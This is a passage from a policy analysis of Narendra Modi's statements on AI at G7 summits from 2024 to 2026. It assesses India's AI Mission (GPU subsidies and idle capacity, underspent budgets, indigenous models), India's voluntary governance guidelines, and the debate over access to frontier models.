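Exclusion and loss of control can both be dangers, but their remedies conflict. Spreading powerful AI quickly helps people who lack it, but it also helps the terrorists Modi had warned of in December 2023, and nobody can recall a model once the public can download it. Keeping the strongest models with a few closely watched companies makes oversight easier but entrenches those companies. In Apulia, Modi leaned towards spreading the technology, and his one specific reservation was cyber security. He did not say what should happen when access and safety conflict.

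Lula's proposal for who should make the rules is the most inclusive and probably the slowest, since nearly 200 countries would have to agree. The G7 can move faster and includes the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, but most of the people AI affects have no say in it. National rules are quicker still, but a company that dislikes one country's rules can take its investment to another, as Reidel's "hedge" shows.

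Modi's position is hard to classify. He spoke of cooperation among all countries, which sounds like Lula, but the two forums he cited have limited membership, and India belongs to both. That may suit a country that wants influence and already has some. Citing these forums doesn't show that he preferred them to the UN, where India had co-sponsored the resolution on AI three months earlier.

Hardly anyone in Apulia asked for binding rules on AI in general. Pope Francis asked for them only for weapons, and Lula's "governance" could mean a treaty or just a permanent forum. Modi used the same word without specifying what he meant. His earlier proposal for a global framework with testing protocols was more concrete, but he didn't repeat it at the G7.

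### The chair's summary

Italy chaired the session and wrote a summary of about two pages (G7 2024). Italy thanked the Pope for a contribution on AI that "enriched and steered the discussion". It reported that the leaders had stressed "human-centric" AI that is transparent and respects workers' and human rights, and had called for "open AI infrastructures and solutions for all". It also warned that AI could badly disrupt the labour market if left unchecked. The summary lists India among those attending and mentions it once more in the part on Africa, where the leaders welcomed the African Union's entry into the G20 under India's presidency. It does not link India, or any other guest country, to a particular point about AI.

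Some of this resembles Modi's speech. He also used "human-centric" and "transparent", and he wanted technology to reach everyone. But these phrases were common long before June 2024. The G7 leaders used similar ones in their communiqué and promised to close digital divides, and Lula had also asked for transparent AI whose benefits everyone shares. With so many possible sources, the overlap is very weak evidence that Modi influenced the summary.

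The Italians did not mention monopoly, mass usage or AI for All. Those mentions would have been better evidence, because these parts of the speech were more Modi's own. The closest phrase is "open AI infrastructures", but Modi's text doesn't mention openness, and mass usage doesn't require it.

Even Francis had little visible influence on the summary. He had supposedly steered the discussion, yet the Italians wrote nothing about banning autonomous weapons or leaving decisions to people. This may be because officials usually draft such texts before leaders meet. An earlier draft or a delegate's account of the closed session could show whether Modi changed any wording, but neither seems to be public.

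## What India and the G7 have done since

In Apulia, Modi committed India only to continuing its work on AI, so the fairest test of his speech is whether that work has brought AI to more people. India has arranged for nearly four times as many chips as it first planned, but getting people to use them has been harder.

### The chips and their users

The IndiaAI Mission aimed to provide at least 10,000 GPUs. The government's Press Information Bureau reported 18,693 in March 2025, in *India's AI Revolution* (2025), and 38,000 that December, in *Transforming India with AI* (2025). The official figure was still just over 38,000 in March 2026, according to News On AIR, the state broadcaster's news service. Outlook Respawn cites about 62,000, but that count covers a wider group of suppliers.

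As planned, most of these chips belong to private data centres. Bidders had offered the 18,693 GPUs and had installed 14,461 of them, according to a 2025 ministry reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament.

veda.ng, a personal website that compiles parliamentary and tender data, found that the advertised price of ₹65 an hour matches the bids for some entry-level chips. The H100, a chip that companies use to train large models, costs more, at around ₹140 an hour before any subsidy, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). A committee can take up to 40% off, according to Thakur, Mehra and Jain (2026), of the Indian Institute of Science, and the full discount would bring the price down to about ₹84. That is still well below the global price of a GPU, which the government put at $2.50 to $3 an hour, or roughly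 ₹220 to ₹260.

Even so, many of the chips are idle. Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reports that only a fifth were in use in March 2026, and attributes this to long deployment times, slow allocation and users' lack of money. veda.ng relays figures from the Economic Times, which cited a letter from the mission to its suppliers. Suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, of which the mission had assigned 12,638 and users were running 7,418. Thakur and colleagues found a much higher allocation figure on the mission's own portal, 22,754 GPUs by November 2025. The two sources may define allocation differently, and allocated GPUs aren't necessarily in use.

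By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,000 GPUs running together could supply that in about ten days. The total probably excludes the companies building large models, because one of them, Sarvam AI, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours.

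Government bodies are the largest group of users by number of projects, with 78 of the 190 approved by March 2026. Startups and small businesses of all kinds had 76, and universities and researchers had most of the rest. These figures don't show who received the most computing time.

In October 2026, a senior official acknowledged to Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government plans to let suppliers rent their chips to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. In a new bidding round for 10,000 more GPUs, it will also buy five years of computing time in advance and pass it on to Indian users as they apply. This should keep the suppliers in business, but it moves the risk of idle chips to the taxpayer and does little for startups that can't afford their share of the bill.

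Outside experts disagree about who should get the chips. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) quotes Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India, who wants to concentrate them on "a few deserving players" because building the most advanced models depends heavily on scale. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, worries that first-come, first-served allocation favours institutions that are already good at writing proposals. He would give researchers on Indian languages and AI safety a basic allocation with little paperwork. Balaji's plan would probably produce better Indian models, but Subbarao's is closer to what Modi said about mass usage. With so many chips idle, India could do much of both for now.

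Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases makes it risky to adapt an existing model to a new task. He also said that founders want predictable access more than cheaper chips.

### The money and the models

The mission has spent very little of its ₹10,372 crore. These are the figures that the ministry gave parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, in crore:

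| Financial year | Budgeted | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | 256.86 by 31 December 2025 |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | Not yet set in March 2026 | Not yet reported in March 2026 |

By the end of 2025, the mission had spent about 2.7% of its five-year budget. The ministry had asked for ₹2,000 crore for 2026–27 and got half. In March 2026 the committee criticised the slow spending and said it had "concerns about the development of a sovereign AI model", citing hardware costs, supply delays and the power and water that data centres use.

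The ministry told the committee that it had already met many of its targets. Officials described the halved budget as part of a deliberate strategy, according to Telecomlive's *AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay*. This defence is partly plausible, because private companies buy the chips and the government pays only a subsidy, so a large GPU count needn't cost it much. But the subsidy rises with use, so low spending could also mean that few people are using the chips.

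Other critics think the money is going to the wrong things. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, while nobody else will collect good data in India's many languages. Computing takes over 40% of the mission's budget, and the datasets platform gets about 2%. The idle chips support his argument. But a team that needs computing today can't wait for prices to fall, and the most advanced models keep needing more computing. Subbarao made a similar point about data without opposing the subsidy.

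The mission's clearest results are its models. The government has chosen 20 proposals, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight for small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property. Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Gnani.AI has released a speech model, Avataar AI a video model, and BharatGen, a university consortium, a set of multilingual models. Sarvam's subsidy was reportedly ₹98.68 crore, in a form that could give the government a 1–2% stake in the company.

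These are real achievements for so little money, and they give Indians some models that no foreign company controls. The models don't match the leading American and Chinese systems. *India AI Mission* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an independent Indian policy institute, noted that labs in those two countries still led the field and that India seemed to focus on spreading AI through everyday life.

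By that standard, the evidence is thin. The government reports 20 AI tools in use across public bodies, but not how many farmers or patients they reach. Bhashini, a separate government translation service that could help people who don't read English, had passed one million downloads by December 2025, three and a half years after its launch. UPI handles billions of payments a month. Bhashini can also reach people through other services built on it, but Indian public AI is still far from mass use.

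In March 2025, India's Press Information Bureau announced that AI in India was no longer "confined to a privileged few or dominated by global tech giants", and warned that leaving AI to the market could create monopolies. Modi's government was then using the word about large companies, but this was nine months after Apulia and doesn't settle what he meant by "monopoly" there. The announcement was premature, as India still depended on foreign firms for advanced chips.

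### The five adjectives in Indian rules

In November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published AI governance guidelines with seven principles, including fairness, accountability and a preference for innovation over restraint. The guidelines recommend against a separate AI law for the time being, on the view that existing laws could deal with most of the risks. They are voluntary, so the five qualities Modi named for AI are legally required only where another law covers them.

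On **transparency**, the guidelines ask for AI that is "understandable by design". Since February 2026, one binding rule has also required online platforms to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. The rule doesn't require developers to publish their training data or chatbots to tell users that they are machines.

**Fair.** Fairness is a principle in the guidelines, and the mission funds research on reducing bias. India's constitution bars the state from discriminating, so someone could challenge a biased government system in court. Someone rejected by a private lender's software would have a weaker case, because no AI rule covers that software.

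**Secure.** India has more law on security than on the other qualities Modi listed. Since 2022, companies have had to report cyber attacks to the government within six hours. The data protection act, which had not taken effect when Modi spoke in Apulia, requires them to protect personal data. The government issued the act's rules in November 2025 and gave companies eighteen months to comply with most of the duties. These laws protect computers and data, but they don't require anyone to test whether a powerful model is dangerous.

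The subsidised GPUs and Bhashini both count as accessible, but nobody has a legal right to either. The government can refuse an application or cut the budget.

**Responsible.** The guidelines include accountability, and their drafters wanted each company's liability to depend on what it did and how risky that was. No AI-specific law yet puts this into practice, so a person harmed by an AI system has to rely on general consumer, criminal or technology law. This was one of Abraham and colleagues' main complaints about the 2018 strategy.

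An AI safety institute could fill part of the gap on testing. The government announced one in January 2025, as a network of research institutions, and invited partners to apply that May. In March 2026, the standing committee's report still listed "Establishing the AI Safety Institute" among the mission's targets, but that list repeats the mission's overall goals, so it doesn't prove that the institute had done nothing. By veda.ng's figures, the whole "safe and trusted AI" component gets only roughly 0.2% of the mission's budget, about a fifth of what the mission sets aside for overheads.

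### Access for other countries

The G7's main promise on access was the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which Italy and the United Nations Development Programme opened in Rome in June 2025. The hub focuses on Africa, and its first programmes were meant to help startups there get computing power and partners. This is a sensible problem to work on, but opening a programme is an early step. India's experience suggests measuring progress by the hours of computing that people actually use, and the hub has yet to show results of that kind.

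On 3 July 2024, less than three weeks after Modi cited GPAI in his Apulia speech, the forum's members met in New Delhi and agreed to merge their work with the OECD's in a new partnership that kept the GPAI name. The partnership had 44 members, and countries outside the OECD, such as India, take part on an equal footing. The merger gave India a forum with more staff and a larger membership, but most of the Global South is still outside it, and it still can't make binding rules.

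The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was a much larger effort, and the first in a series of global AI summits to be held in the Global South. India spent ₹65 crore on it, and large Indian companies announced plans to invest more than $100 billion in AI infrastructure and related projects, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*. Announced investments often shrink or arrive late, and data centres in India won't necessarily help other countries in the Global South, such as Kenya or Bolivia.

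Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. It included a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI and a platform for countries to share uses of AI that had worked for them. The platform resembles NITI Aayog's 2018 "garage" idea, in which other developing countries would adopt tools built in India. The declaration did not commit anyone to pay for chips or open up a model, which probably helped it attract so many endorsements.

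Lula argued there that no other forum could replace the UN in governing AI, as ANBA reported. The strongest support for his position is that a country outside both the G7 and GPAI still has a seat at the UN. But Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the same summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and a UN agreement without the United States would have little power over them. Both sides signed the text from India's summit because it required very little of them.

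### Modi at Kananaskis and Evian

In February 2025, Modi co-chaired the Paris AI summit with Macron, where he offered to host the one in New Delhi. He spoke about AI again at the next two G7 summits.

At the G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, Modi spoke in a session on energy and connected it with AI. He had treated the two as separate subjects in Apulia. According to PMIndia's summary, he said that AI used a lot of energy and that countries needed a strategy to run it on clean power. He also called for secure supplies of critical minerals, which chips and batteries need. He said that good, diverse data was essential for responsible AI and that India had plenty of it. He again described global governance as key without proposing a form for it.

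The session at Evian, France, on 17 June 2026 was about AI alone, and Modi was much more specific. According to PMIndia's text of the speech, he warned about deepfakes, misinformation and the exploitation of children. He asked for AI systems that are safe by design, common standards and testing, wider use of watermarks, and benefits for "all countries of the Global South". He had mentioned almost none of this in Apulia, though he had raised deepfakes, testing and watermarks in December 2023.

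He also presented India's AI principles, called MANAV, which he had introduced in New Delhi. The word means "human" in Hindi, and its letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate systems. Under "accessible", he had said in New Delhi that AI should be a multiplier and not a monopoly, which restated his sentence from Apulia and applied it directly to AI. In Evian he linked MANAV to a message from the new pope, Leo XIV, about keeping meaningful human control. He had not responded when Francis made a similar point in Apulia.

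Modi gave civil aviation and shipping as examples of successful "common global rules". International treaties govern both, so this is the closest he has come at a G7 summit to asking for binding rules on AI. But he said only that countries could draw lessons from them, and a lesson could be as modest as adopting a shared testing method.

Modi's position changed most on who should have access to AI. In Apulia he said India would work with every other country to make AI accessible, among other aims. In Evian he said that "democratic nations" should have access to the most advanced ("frontier") AI models to protect critical infrastructure from cyber attacks. In his post on X, which *PM Modi at G7 Summit* (2026) quotes in full, he wrote "all democratic countries".

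One statement was a general promise of cooperation, and the other concerned models that can find weaknesses in software. Such models help attackers as well as defenders, so it is reasonable to be more selective about who gets them. Modi also kept some of his earlier language, calling for "broad and inclusive" access and promising to work with all partners.

Still, parts of his argument conflict with each other. He said that no country could be secure in cyberspace unless all countries were, which is a reason to help non-democracies defend their hospitals and power grids too. He also promised AI's benefits to the Global South, but many countries there are not democracies and, under his wording, would not get the models. He didn't say who would decide which countries qualify. The test would suit India, because India would pass it and China would not.

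The timing helps explain the change. A week before the summit, the United States had suspended foreigners' access to the most advanced models from Anthropic, an American AI company, on national security grounds. ThePrint reported that delegates in Evian were discussing an exemption for "trusted partners". India had already been in talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos, its most powerful model for cyber security, according to ORF America's *Securing Access to Frontier AI*. Modi didn't mention any company or the American decision, but Silicon Canals, a technology news site, presented his remark as a response to the risk that decision had exposed. That seems right, since he was asking for access to this kind of model.

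The OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026) reports that American officials assured India later that month that its access would continue. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. The episode made Modi's earlier complaint about monopoly more concrete, because it showed that a decision in Washington could cut India off from the best defensive tools overnight, however many GPUs India subsidised.
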